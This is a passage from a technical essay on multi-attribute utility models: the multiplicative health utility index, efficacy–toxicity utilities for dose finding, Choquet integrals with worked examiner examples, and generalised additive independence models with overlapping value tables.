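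The interaction in the index doesn't change trade-offs. In the Canadian version, someone who can hear prefers being unable to walk (0.42) to having severe pain (0.38). Total deafness multiplies both products by 0.61, which lowers the scores to 0.11 and 0.09 but keeps the order. The interaction does change the size of a benefit. Relieving severe pain gains 0.62 for a person who can walk and 0.36 for one who can't. Over ten years that is 6.2 QALYs against 3.6, so an agency that funds whatever produces the most QALYs would give priority to people who can walk. A sum of logarithms would rank the health states in the same order, but the sizes of the benefits would differ, which could change which treatments get funded.

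Other health measures show similar patterns. Cuervo, Castejón and colleagues (2014), in *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index*, used five dimensions and obtained two sets of constants for losses, summing to 2.076 and 3.158, which gave c values of −0.911 and −0.994. When c is close to −1, the formula is nearly a pure product of the remaining health on each dimension, so quite different totals lead to nearly the same kind of interaction.

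The product form also makes it easy to replace one part of an index. The original hearing scale has only six levels, and 118 of 126 people in a Canadian sample had a perfect score on it. *Derivation and Initial Validation of the Utility Function* (Dixon, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a multiplicative function of seven aspects of hearing, including tinnitus, locating sounds and enjoying music. On the new scale, 66 of the same 126 people had a perfect score. Its result goes into the Mark 3 formula as the hearing multiplier, and the other seven multipliers stay the same. This works only if preferences among gambles on the seven aspects don't depend on the rest of a person's health.

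Some of the index's developers also tried the more flexible multilinear model. *A multilinear multi-attribute utility function for the health utilities index mark 3* (Torrance, Feeny and colleagues, 1998) presented a version at a conference, but the standard formula is still multiplicative.

### Efficacy and toxicity in cancer trials

Early cancer trials look for a dose that works without harming too many patients. Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, propose choosing each dose with a utility function of two probabilities, that a patient responds to the drug and that a patient suffers serious toxicity. They assume that each is utility independent of the other, which gives

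U = 0.25u_E + 0.15u_T + 0.6u_Eu_T.

Here u_E rises from 0 to 1 as the response rate rises from 0 to 100%, and u_T rises from 0 to 1 as the toxicity rate falls from 100% to 0. A drug that works for everyone but is toxic to everyone has a utility of 0.25, and a drug that neither works nor causes toxicity has a utility of 0.15. The large interaction means efficacy is worth much more when the drug is safe. Raising the response rate from 0 to 100% adds 0.25 if every patient suffers toxicity and 0.85 if none does.

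To find the shape of u_E, a statistician might ask clinicians which guaranteed response rate would be as good as a 50–50 gamble between 40% and 60%. Hall and colleagues expect an answer below 50% when both rates are better than the standard treatment, because clinicians would avoid risk. They use a different curve for rates below the standard and count losses there twice as heavily as gains. Two pairs of equally good combinations of efficacy and toxicity provide two equations for the constants 0.25 and 0.15, and the interaction constant is 1 minus their sum.

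Hall and colleagues simulated 2,000 trials in each of ten scenarios, with four doses and up to 45 patients per trial. They compared their method with one that uses straight lines for u_E and u_T. In one scenario where the 40 mg dose was best under both methods, the new method selected it in 55% of trials and the comparator in 29%. In another scenario, the new method selected the best dose in 47% of trials and the comparator in 28%. The comparator did better in a scenario where the lowest dose was best, selecting it in 39% of trials compared with 31% for the new method.

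These results support curved functions, but they are not evidence for the interaction, because both methods used the same constants and the same interaction of 0.6. A closer test is a variant of the comparator with constants of 0.5 and 0.3, which leaves an interaction of only 0.2. The variant changed the results little except in one scenario, where 40 mg gave a response rate of 75% and a toxicity rate of 23%, and 50 mg gave 85% and 35%. The larger interaction gives utilities of 0.65 for 40 mg and 0.64 for 50 mg, while the smaller one gives 0.72 and 0.73, so 50 mg becomes the best dose.

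This reversal is consistent with preferential independence. Changing k while keeping the same single-dimension functions can change the ranking of sure outcomes, just as adding Smith and Dyer's scores instead of multiplying them did. With k = 16, the formula of Hall and colleagues becomes

1 + 16U = (1 + 4u_E) × (1 + 2.4u_T),

so a sum of the logarithms of these two factors would rank doses with known response and toxicity rates in exactly the same order. The utility scale is needed because a trial has to choose doses before anyone knows those rates.

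### People who average before they combine

All of Keeney and Raiffa's models combine the dimensions of each possible outcome, then average over the probabilities. Ke and Zhang point out that people may do the reverse. Suppose a policy gives an income of 1 to one of two people, chosen by a coin toss, and nothing to the other. Let a policymaker value incomes a and b at a + b + ab. If she combines first, each outcome is worth 1, so the policy is worth 1, the same as giving the income to a particular person for certain. If she averages first, each person's expected income is ½, and the policy is worth ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25. She then prefers the coin toss to giving the income to either person for certain, perhaps because it gives both a fair chance. No utility function can produce this preference, because the expected utility of a gamble can't exceed the utility of its best outcome.

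A policymaker who averages over each generation's possible outcomes before combining the generations ignores the correlation between them, so she is indifferent between the policy that makes both generations rich or both poor and the one that makes exactly one of them rich, even though her formula contains a product. Indifference in such a test is therefore evidence for an additive utility function only if the person also maximises expected utility.

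Others may evaluate one dimension conditionally on another. Suppose a third policy makes the young generation's wealth independent of the old generation's, so all four combinations are equally likely. A policymaker who values social mobility may prefer it to both earlier policies. Combining first can't explain this preference, because the third policy is an equal mixture of the other two, so its expected utility is halfway between theirs. Averaging first can't explain it either, because each generation's chance of wealth is 50% under all three. Ke and Zhang's general model uses a tree to show which dimensions a person evaluates jointly, separately or conditionally. They prove that the person's preferences determine a unique simplest tree.

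Their theory raises a problem for methods that estimate constants from gambles. Suppose the value function is (a + b + ab)/3, which runs from 0 to 1, and people are asked what probability p makes a gamble between the best and worst outcomes as good as having a at its best and b at its worst. Someone who combines the attributes before averaging over the outcomes answers ⅓, which is the correct constant. Someone who averages each attribute first sets (2p + p²)/3 equal to ⅓ and answers about 0.41. An analyst who used two such answers as the constants for a and b would estimate the interaction at 0.17, about half its true size.

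## The case for weighting groups of dimensions with the Choquet integral

The multilinear model represents interactions by adding products to a sum. Another approach, the Choquet integral, keeps the weighted average but lets the weights depend on how an option's scores rank against each other. The mathematician Gustave Choquet published the formula in 1953. David Schmeidler used it in the 1980s to describe choices in which people do not know the probabilities, and since the early 1990s researchers have also applied it to options with several dimensions. Michel Grabisch and Christophe Labreuche developed much of the theory for this later use.

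### Four students

*Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2004) explains the approach with the example of a university director who selects students by their marks out of 20 in mathematics, statistics and languages. The example below replaces the director with an examiner, statistics with physics, and languages with literature.

| Subject | Student A | Student B | Student C | Student D |
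|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Physics | 13 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Literature | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

The examiner cares most about scientific ability, and a good mark in either mathematics or physics is evidence of it. If two students are both strong in mathematics, she prefers the one who is better at literature, so she prefers B to A. If both are weak in mathematics, she wants other evidence of scientific ability, so she prefers C to D.

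Students A and B have the same mark in mathematics, and C and D differ from them only in having a lower mathematics mark of 6. Grabisch and Labreuche conclude that no weighted sum can represent such preferences. No other additive model can either, whatever the shape of its functions, because physics and literature as a pair are not preferentially independent of mathematics. The students are therefore a better argument for the Choquet integral than an example in Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, that shows only a taste for balance. An additive model with curved functions can also represent that taste.

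### Computing the integral

A capacity μ gives a weight to every group of dimensions. The empty group has weight 0, the group of all dimensions has weight 1, and adding a dimension to a group never lowers its weight. A group's weight is the overall score, as a share of the maximum, that an option gets with full marks on every dimension in the group and zero on the rest. The following capacity fits the examiner's preferences, with M for mathematics, P for physics and L for literature.

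| Group | M | P | L | MP | ML | PL | MPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 |

Mathematics and physics together weigh hardly more than either alone. Mathematics and literature together weigh more than the sum of their separate weights.

The Choquet integral builds up an option's value from its lowest score. Student A has at least 7 in all three subjects, which contributes 7 × 1. Mathematics and physics both rise another 6 points, to 13, which contributes 6 × 0.50. Mathematics alone rises the last 3 points, which contributes 3 × 0.45. In general, if the scores in increasing order are s₁, …, sₙ, and Gᵢ is the group of dimensions with the scores sᵢ, …, sₙ, then

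C = s₁μ(G₁) + (s₂ − s₁)μ(G₂) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁)μ(Gₙ).

| Student | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 × 1 + 6 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.45 | 11.35 |
| B | 9 × 1 + 2 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.45 | 12.25 |
| C | 6 × 1 + 1 × 0.80 + 6 × 0.45 | 9.50 |
| D | 6 × 1 + 3 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.45 | 9.30 |

B now scores higher than A, and C higher than D. Many other capacities would give the same result. B beats A whenever 1 + μ(M) > 2μ(MP), and C beats D whenever 2μ(P) > μ(PL). (Grabisch and Labreuche print the first inequality the wrong way round, but they are right that the two are compatible.)

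Collecting the terms for each subject turns the integral into a weighted average, with different weights for each rank order of the marks.

| Marks from highest to lowest | Weight of mathematics | Weight of physics | Weight of literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, P, L | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| M, L, P | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| P, M, L | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| P, L, M | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| L, M, P | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
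| L, P, M | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Students A and B are in the top row, where literature weighs ten times as much as physics. Students C and D are in the fourth row, where physics weighs more.

If the weight of every group is the sum of the weights of its members, all six rows are the same and the integral is an ordinary weighted average. If every group except the full one has weight 0, the integral equals the lowest score, which the schedulers used to judge their timetables. If every group except the empty one has weight 1, the integral equals the highest score.

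### Average importance and interaction

Literature has the smallest weight of the three subjects on its own, but it adds a lot to a good mark in science. To measure a dimension's overall importance, analysts use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. It averages the weight that dimension i adds to each group K that does not already contain it:

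φᵢ = Σ [k!(n − k − 1)!/n!] × [μ(K ∪ i) − μ(K)],

where k is the number of dimensions in K. This equals the average weight of the dimension over all rank orders, so one can read it off the columns of the last table. Mathematics has a Shapley value of 0.325, physics 0.275 and literature 0.40. The values always add up to 1.

These averages count every rank order equally, however rare it is among the actual options. If all the applicants had their best mark in mathematics and their worst in literature, physics would have a weight of 0.05 in every comparison, although its Shapley value is 0.275.

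Murofushi and Soneda proposed a matching index for pairs in 1993. With only two dimensions, their interaction index is μ(ij) − μ(i) − μ(j). A positive value means that the dimensions are complementary, so good scores on both are worth more than the two separate weights suggest. A negative value means that they are redundant. With more dimensions, the index averages this difference over the groups K that contain neither i nor j:

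Iᵢⱼ = Σ [k!(n − k − 2)!/(n − 1)!] × [μ(K ∪ ij) − μ(K ∪ i) − μ(K ∪ j) + μ(K)].

For mathematics and physics, the difference is 0.50 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.40 without literature and 1 − 0.90 − 0.80 + 0.30 = −0.40 with it, so the index is −0.40. The index is 0.15 for mathematics and literature and 0.05 for physics and literature. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) extends the index to value functions of any form on dimensions with several levels, so an analyst can measure interactions without assuming a Choquet integral.

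### Keeping only pairs

In the examiner's capacity, the interaction within each pair is the same with or without the third subject. Such a capacity is called two-additive, and it leaves out all interactions among three or more dimensions. The integral then has three kinds of terms:

C = Σ (φᵢ − ½Σⱼ|Iᵢⱼ|) sᵢ + Σ Iᵢⱼ min(sᵢ, sⱼ) + Σ |Iᵢⱼ| max(sᵢ, sⱼ).

The minima are for pairs with positive interaction and the maxima for pairs with negative interaction. For the examiner, this gives

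C = 0.05M + 0.05P + 0.30L + 0.40 max(M, P) + 0.15 min(M, L) + 0.05 min(P, L).

The coefficients are never negative and add up to 1, so each is a term's share of the highest possible score. The term with coefficient 0.40 accounts for most of the reversal. Dropping from 13 to 11 in physics leaves the higher science mark unchanged when mathematics is 16, but when mathematics is 6 it lowers that mark by 2 points and the term by 0.80.

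An equivalent formula starts from the average weighted by Shapley values and corrects it for gaps between scores:

C = Σ φᵢsᵢ − ½Σ Iᵢⱼ|sᵢ − sⱼ|.

Student A's average is 11.575. Mathematics and physics are redundant, so the gap between them adds 0.60. Literature complements both sciences, so the gaps between it and them subtract 0.825, and the result is again 11.35.

Grabisch and Labreuche think it is enough in most applications to model interactions between pairs of dimensions, partly because people find it hard to understand an interaction among three or more. That difficulty is a reason to choose a simpler model, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences contain only pairwise interactions.

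An analyst who follows Keeney's advice to redefine the dimensions could handle these students even more simply. If the higher of the two science marks counts for 60% and literature for 40%, students A to D score 12.4, 13.2, 10.6 and 10.2, which ranks them as the examiner wants. This formula is a sum over two dimensions, science and literature, but it is also a Choquet integral over the original three, so the two approaches can give the same result. The Choquet integral is more useful when a dimension interacts with several others and merging them all would leave few dimensions to add up.

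### Options with the same rank order

Within any row of the table of weights, the integral is an ordinary weighted average. Changing a mark that two students share can therefore reverse which student is preferred only if it changes the rank order of a student's own marks. Grabisch and Labreuche found that, because of this limit, the integral cannot represent the preferences in a slightly changed version of their own example. They use marks from −10 to 10. The following students have those marks with 10 added to each.

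| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 14 | 16 | 7 |
| F | 14 | 15 | 8 |
| G | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| H | 9 | 15 | 8 |

Suppose the examiner regards marks above 10 as good. Her reasons for preferring B to A and C to D then lead her to prefer F to E and G to H. But physics is the highest mark and literature the lowest for all four students, so any given capacity applies the same set of subject weights to each student. If F scores higher than E, H must score higher than G by the same margin. With the capacity above, the margin is 0.05 in both cases. The integral can make literature count for more when the mathematics mark is high compared with the other marks, but the examiner's rule depends on whether the mathematics mark is above 10.

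Grabisch and Labreuche respond with a more general model, the bi-capacity, which gives a weight to every combination of a group of good scores and a group of bad ones. It can represent the preferences over E, F, G and H, but not the examiner's rule for every possible student. They prove that no continuous, piecewise linear function that never falls as a score rises can represent the rule in full. The linear formulas for strong and weak students must agree when the mathematics mark is exactly 10, whatever the other marks are. This is possible only if physics and literature each have the same weight in both formulas, but the rule requires different weights. Grabisch and Labreuche suggest dropping the rule when mathematics is the mark closest to the neutral level, since the distinction between good and bad then means little to the examiner.

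The multilinear model avoids this problem because it is not piecewise linear. Let m, p and l be the marks divided by 20, and let

U = 0.30m + 0.45p + 0.25l − 0.20mp + 0.20ml.

Physics then has a weight of 0.45 − 0.20m and literature 0.25 + 0.20m. The two weights are equal when the mathematics mark is 10. Literature weighs more above that mark and physics weighs more below it, so the formula agrees with the examiner's rule for all eight students and every other combination of marks. The example that motivates the Choquet integral therefore shows that a sum is inadequate, but it is not a reason to prefer the integral to a multilinear model.

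For the home-buyer who values garden, closeness and sun at x + y + z + 2xz, the Choquet integral is the wrong model, because the trade-off between garden and closeness changes with every small increase in sun. A Choquet integral with continuous value functions would keep that trade-off fixed until the score for sun exceeded one of the other scores. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) uses an extension in which the capacity can change with the level of the scores, but this requires assessing more weights.

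The multilinear model has the opposite weakness. When one score rises and the others stay fixed, the model's overall value changes along a straight line, so either every such rise matters or none does. This means it cannot represent the preferences of the schedulers, for whom raising a score matters only until it reaches the lowest of the others. The Choquet integral suits people who judge an option by its weakest score, or who think one strength can make another unnecessary.

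### Preferences on a single dimension

A Choquet integral never falls when a score rises. Timonin (2016), in *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets*, includes the corresponding condition among his axioms. If one level of a dimension is strictly better than another for some levels of the other dimensions, it must be at least as good for all of them. This is more permissive than weak independence because it allows a strict preference to become indifference, as the schedulers' does, but it does not allow a reversal. The gourmet who prefers red wine with beef and white with fish needs a wine score that is higher for red with beef and higher for white with fish, which no capacity can provide.

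### What price matches what speed?

To rank an option's scores, an analyst has to compare levels on different dimensions. This seems reasonable when every dimension is marked out of 20, but most decisions have no such marks. Grabisch and Labreuche give the example of asking whether a car's fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 kilometres is better than a top speed of 200 kilometres per hour. They say the question generally makes no sense to the person choosing. Timonin adds that using the Choquet integral would require comparing a car's colour with its fuel consumption.

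In an additive model, changing one dimension's zero point or unit does no harm if the analyst adjusts the weights. In a Choquet integral, either change can alter which dimension has the higher score, and therefore which weights apply.

Suppose a health agency gives severity alone a weight of 0, health gain alone 0.2, and both together 1. Grabisch and Labreuche would call health gain a veto, because no group without it has any weight. A drug with no health gain therefore scores 0, however severe the disease. A treatment with health gain g for a disease of severity s has a value of 0.2g + 0.8 min(g, s). One treatment gains 2 QALYs for a disease of severity 30, and another gains 1.5 QALYs for a disease of severity 90.

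| Points for each QALY | Value of 2 QALYs, severity 30 | Value of 1.5 QALYs, severity 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 30 |
| 50 | 44 | 75 |

Which treatment ranks first depends on whether the scale assigns 20 or 50 points per QALY, and changing the capacity cannot undo this effect. With 20 points per QALY, the treatment for the severe disease scores exactly 30 and the other treatment scores at least 30 under any capacity that gives a useless drug a score of 0. With a multilinear model, an analyst could adjust the coefficients to keep the same ranking on either scale.

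Analysts often assume a common scale without testing it. Timonin (2016), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, criticises Li and others' 2012 analysis of TripAdvisor reviews, which used capacities to find out what different groups of travellers considered important in a hotel. The analysis treated four stars for location as equivalent to four stars for cleanliness, and Timonin sees no real evidence for this. The stars may only rank hotels within each dimension, and the step from one star to two may not equal the step from four to five.

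### Building a common scale

Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008), in *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, propose building the scale from two reference levels on each dimension. The neutral level is neither good nor bad, and the good level would fully satisfy the person, even if better levels exist. On every dimension, the neutral level scores 0 and the good level scores 1.

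To score the other levels of fuel consumption, the analyst describes cars that are neutral in every other respect and asks how much more attractive one is than another. In the MACBETH method, for example, there are six possible answers, from "very weak" to "extreme". Because the other dimensions stay at neutral, the analyst doesn't have to assume independence. The analyst determines the capacity by asking similar questions about cars that are good on one group of dimensions and neutral on the rest.

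A car buyer then only has to say which consumption is good and which speed is good, instead of comparing 5 litres with 200 kilometres per hour directly. But "good" has to mean the same degree of satisfaction on both dimensions, so a buyer with stricter standards for speed than for consumption would distort the scale. Grabisch and Labreuche admit that it is debatable whether such absolute levels exist. To support the idea, they cite Herbert Simon's theory that people look for options that are good enough, and practical applications in which people could name the levels.

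Grabisch and colleagues also use the reference levels to argue against the multilinear model. They require an option with the same score on every dimension to have that score overall. Suppose two redundant dimensions each have a weight of 0.9, so the coefficient of their product is −0.8. An option that scores 1 on both has a multilinear value of 1, but one that scores 3 on both has a value of 2.7 + 2.7 − 7.2 = −1.8. The Choquet integral gives 3. This is a serious fault in the multilinear model if scores can exceed 1, but an analyst can prevent it by giving the best available level a score of 1. The requirement also makes sense only if the dimensions already share a scale.

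The ordinary Choquet integral fails another requirement when scores can be negative. If two dimensions each have a weight of 0.3 and one stays at neutral, scoring one point above neutral on the other adds 0.3, but scoring one point below subtracts 0.7. This conflicts with the scale that the analyst built by varying that dimension alone. Grabisch and colleagues therefore recommend the Šipoš integral, a variant that applies the same capacity separately to the positive and negative scores and subtracts one result from the other.

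Abastante, Corrente and colleagues (2017), in *Using a new parsimonious AHP methodology combined with the Choquet integral*, took a different approach to evaluating 21 social housing projects in the Piedmont region of Italy. They used the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), in which people compare items two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9. Nine of the ten criteria had no numerical scale, and comparing every pair of projects on those nine would have taken 1,890 judgements, or more than 31 hours at one a minute. Instead, experts rated each project directly and compared only a few reference ratings, and the analysts interpolated values for the other ratings.

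Abastante and colleagues tested this shortcut on about 100 students, who estimated the areas of ten geometric figures. The shortcut gave better results than the full set of comparisons. But area is a single dimension, and the estimates had correct answers. The experiment therefore supports using the shortcut to measure one criterion, but it does not show whether equal scores on two criteria mean equal satisfaction.

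Under Timonin's axioms, an analyst can infer the common scale from preferences without asking for it. Suppose a student's literature mark stays below the other two. When mathematics is higher than physics, the weights are 0.45 for mathematics and 0.05 for physics, so a point in mathematics is worth nine points in physics. When physics is higher, the weights are swapped. The examiner's indifference curves therefore have a corner where the two marks are equal. An analyst who did not know that the marks were comparable could find the mathematics mark that matches 12 in physics by finding where the trade-off jumps. The same method could match a fuel consumption to a top speed.

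This answers the objection in principle, since a match between levels on different dimensions then has observable consequences. It works only for dimensions that interact, because without an interaction the indifference curves have no corner and any match would be arbitrary. The analyst also has to estimate the scale and the capacity together, which is harder than estimating a capacity on a given scale.

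Timonin concedes that it is hard to grasp what such a match means to the person. He points to psychological experiments in which people match the intensity of unlike things, such as loudness and colour, and to a question from Daniel Kahneman: if Julie could read at the age of four, how tall is a man who is as tall as Julie was precocious? People can answer, perhaps by finding a height about as unusual as reading at four. But a price and a speed can be equally unusual without being equally satisfying, so being able to match rarity only weakly supports a common scale of value. Looking for the jump in trade-offs is a more direct test. If a buyer's trade-offs change only gradually, as the home-buyer's do, there is no corner, and a Choquet integral does not describe the buyer's preferences.

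## The case for adding functions of small groups of dimensions

The home-buyer's formula, x + y + z + 2xz, becomes a sum of two parts if garden and sun share a function: x + z + 2xz depends only on those two dimensions, and y depends only on closeness to work. Peter Fishburn introduced the general form of this idea in 1967. In a generalised additive model, the analyst chooses groups of dimensions G₁, …, Gₘ and gives each option the value

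V = f₁(levels on G₁) + … + fₘ(levels on Gₘ).

The groups may overlap. If each contains a single dimension, the model is the ordinary additive one. Some of the formulas in the last two sections also have this form. The examiner's multilinear formula needs only two groups, one of mathematics and physics and the other of mathematics and literature. A two-additive Choquet integral adds minima and maxima of pairs, so it is a sum over pairs once the scores are on a common scale.

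Decision analysts rarely used Fishburn's model. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted it in the 1990s because they wanted programs to store and use preferences over far more options than anyone could list.

### A meal in two tables

Suppose a diner chooses a main course, a wine and a dessert. The value of the meal is the sum of two entries, one from each of two tables.

| | Red | White |
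|---|---|---|
| Beef | 8 | 6 |
| Fish | 0 | 4 |

| Fruit | Cake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |

The diner, like the gourmet, prefers red wine to white with beef and white to red with fish. No additive model or Choquet integral can represent this reversal.

The tables also represent a trade-off between wine and dessert that depends on the main course. The diner prefers the wrong wine with cake to the right wine with fruit when the main course is beef (9 against 8), but has the opposite preference when it is fish (3 against 4).

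These two groups do not overlap, so the model does no more than Keeney's method of merging two dimensions into one. It can do more when groups overlap. Suppose the diner prefers fruit after beef, which is filling, and cake after fish. The main course now interacts with both the wine and the dessert, so Keeney's method would merge all three into one dimension. A generalised additive model can instead use one table for main course and wine and another for main course and dessert.

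| | Red | White | Fruit | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The best meal is beef with red wine and fruit, worth 10. If a restaurant offers ten main courses, ten wines and ten desserts, the two tables hold 200 numbers, while a list of all possible meals would hold 1,000. Finding the best meal is also quicker, because one can pick the best wine and the best dessert separately for each main course and then compare the ten results.

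Gonzales and Perny (2005), in *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty*, extend this search to longer chains of overlapping groups. (GAI stands for generalised additive independence.) In their example with eight dimensions, tables with 37 entries determine the order of 1,440 options. They also show how to fill in the tables when no gambles are involved. Once the main course is fixed, the values of wine and dessert add up, so an analyst can measure them with standard sequences. The analyst then repeats this for other main courses and asks a few more questions to put the results on the same scale.

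### The condition on gambles

Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, covered the case where the numbers also have to represent choices among gambles. They proved that a utility function is a sum of functions of given groups of dimensions exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to the combinations of levels within each group. This condition is additive independence applied to groups instead of single dimensions.

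The first version of the meal, with dessert in a group of its own, illustrates the condition. One gamble is a coin toss between beef, red wine and cake (11) and fish, white wine and fruit (4). The other is a coin toss between beef, red wine and fruit (8) and fish, white wine and cake (7). Both give a 50% chance of each pairing of main course and wine, and a 50% chance of each dessert. Both average 7.5, so the diner should be indifferent. But a diner who would hate to get the worse main course and the worse dessert together would prefer the second gamble. The tables could still rank this diner's meals correctly, but their averages would not predict the diner's choices among gambles.

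A sum implies the condition because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of each function depends only on the probabilities within its group. To prove the converse, Bacchus and Grove treat each group as one merged dimension. When groups overlap, their merged levels must match on the dimensions they share, since a meal can't have beef in one group and fish in the other. So only some combinations of merged levels are possible, and Fishburn had already proved that the theorem on additive independence holds for restricted sets of this kind.

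Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could judge the whole condition directly, so they propose finding the groups by asking about two dimensions at a time. The analyst draws a point for each dimension and links two points if, with all the other dimensions fixed, the person cares which levels on those two go together. In their example, being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. A coin toss between both and neither averages 2.5, whereas an equal chance of each of the four combinations averages 2, so the analyst links health and wealth. The groups are the largest sets of points that are all linked to each other.

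This procedure can produce groups that are too large. If a utility function is f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z), every pair of dimensions has a link, so the procedure puts all three in one group, although a table for each pair would be enough.

Sums over groups also make expected utility easier to calculate, because the analyst needs only the probabilities of combinations of levels within each group. A product of eight terms, like the health index, generally requires the probabilities of combinations of all eight levels. Engel and Wellman (2008) therefore describe the multilinear and other decompositions that follow from utility independence as less convenient.

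### Moving value between the tables

The entries in overlapping tables are not unique. In the second version of the meal, adding 6 to both wine entries for fish and subtracting 6 from both dessert entries for fish leaves the total for every meal unchanged.

| | Red | White | Fruit | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 6 | 10 | −6 | −3 |

Every meal has the same total as before, and the best meal still contains beef, but fish with white wine now has the highest entry in the table for main course and wine. An analyst can move any amount between two tables in this way, provided that the amount depends only on the dimensions they share. Such moves do not change comparisons within a row, so white wine remains 4 points better than red with fish. Because they can change comparisons between rows of a single table, those comparisons are meaningless until the analyst has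 fixed how to divide the value of the main course between the tables.

Gonzales and Perny settle the division by choosing a reference meal. Here it is fish with red wine and fruit, and fruit must score 0 after every main course. The dessert entries are then 0 and −1 after beef and 0 and 3 after fish, and the wine entries are 10 and 8 with beef and 0 and 4 with fish. If exact matches are always available, the tables are now unique except for the unit. The wine entries can also be read directly as the values of the meals that end with fruit.

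Fixing reference levels makes it possible to ask a person about one group of dimensions at a time. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) propose questions about a single group, with only the few dimensions that interact with those in the group held at reference levels. The person does not have to imagine complete options, which may have dozens of dimensions.

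Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, object that a reference option does not always make the tables easy to understand. Their example is

y + xz + max(x, y) = 2y + x(z + 1) − min(x, y).

The left side is a sum of terms that never fall when a level rises. Braziunas's method, with x = y = z = 0 as the reference, produces the right side, whose last term falls as x and y rise. Grabisch and Labreuche conclude that the separate functions have no well-defined meaning. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because when z = 0 the last term measures how much less is gained by raising x and y together than the sum of the gains from raising each alone. But someone who read the term as a score for x and y would get the direction of preference wrong.

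### When every table can rise

Grabisch and Labreuche's main theorem is about two-additive models, in which every group has one or two dimensions. Suppose each dimension has finitely many levels and a better level on one dimension never lowers the total. Then the model can be written like the left side, as a sum of functions that are never negative and never fall when a level rises.

Grabisch and Labreuche scale the models so that the worst option has value 0 and the best has value 1. Any weighted average of two such models is another one, so the models form a solid with flat faces. They show that every corner of this solid is a model that takes only the values 0 and 1 and depends on at most two dimensions. Each model in the solid is a weighted average of corners. Adding up the weighted corners that depend on the same pair of dimensions gives a table for that pair, and the table rises because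 each corner does.

The theorem makes these models much easier to fit with a computer. With ten dimensions of five levels each, a two-additive model has 1,175 unknown entries. Checking that no improvement lowers the total takes 78,125,000 inequalities, because each improvement must be checked at every combination of levels on the other dimensions. Requiring instead that no improvement lowers the value in any single table takes only 1,840 inequalities, and the theorem ensures that this excludes no model in the class.

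The theorem does not make the tables unique. In the home-buyer's formula, x can be a separate term or part of the function for garden and sun, and all the functions are rising in both versions. The theorem also does not cover the diner, for whom neither wine is better with every main course. Grabisch and Labreuche assume weak independence because they think it holds in most decision problems, but researchers in artificial intelligence often want to represent preferences that violate it.

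### Bonuses and penalties

A second line of work starts from the ordinary sum and adds corrections for particular pairs. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński set it out in *Robust ordinal regression for value functions handling interacting criteria* (2014). Their method, UTA-GMS-INT, extends a family of methods that look for additive value functions consistent with a person's comparisons of a few options. The value of an option is

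V = Σ uᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ bᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σ pᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where b is a bonus for pairs of dimensions that reinforce each other and p is a penalty for pairs that partly replace each other. Bonuses and penalties are never negative, and neither falls when a level rises.

*Multiattribute Utility Theory, Ordinal Regression and Robust Ordinal Regression* (Greco, 2018) illustrates the formula with a dean who prefers student 2 to student 1 and student 3 to student 4. The only bonus is 0.03, for a good mark in mathematics together with at least a medium mark in literature.

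| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good, 0.03 | medium, 0.28 | bad, 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | good, 0.03 | bad, 0 | medium, 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 3 | medium, 0.02 | medium, 0.28 | bad, 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | medium, 0.02 | bad, 0 | medium, 0.26 | 0 | 0.28 |

Without the bonus, student 2 would score 0.29 and rank below student 1. The dean's preferences reverse as the examiner's did, so no additive model can fit them.

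The method needs no common scale because the analyst never has to decide which of an option's levels is the highest. A bonus for speed and price is an entry in a table with speeds along one side and prices along the other, and it is already in units of overall value. The analyst doesn't have to judge whether 200 km/h is as good as €35,000. *Robust Ordinal Regression*, by Corrente, Greco and colleagues, gives the need for this comparison as an objection to the Choquet integral.

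Greco also argues that no Choquet integral can fit the dean's preferences. This is true only if "medium" has the same score in every subject. Suppose bad marks score 0, good marks score 1, and medium scores 0.2 in mathematics but 0.5 in physics and literature. Let the capacity be 0.4 for mathematics, 0.45 for physics, 0.1 for literature, 0.5 for mathematics with physics, and 0.9 for mathematics with literature. The four students then score 0.45, 0.65, 0.235 and 0.21, which matches the dean's preferences. So the example does not show that bonuses can represent preferences that a Choquet integral can't. Their advantage here is that the dean can use them without deciding how a medium mark in one subject compares with a medium mark in another.

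### Keeping the total from falling

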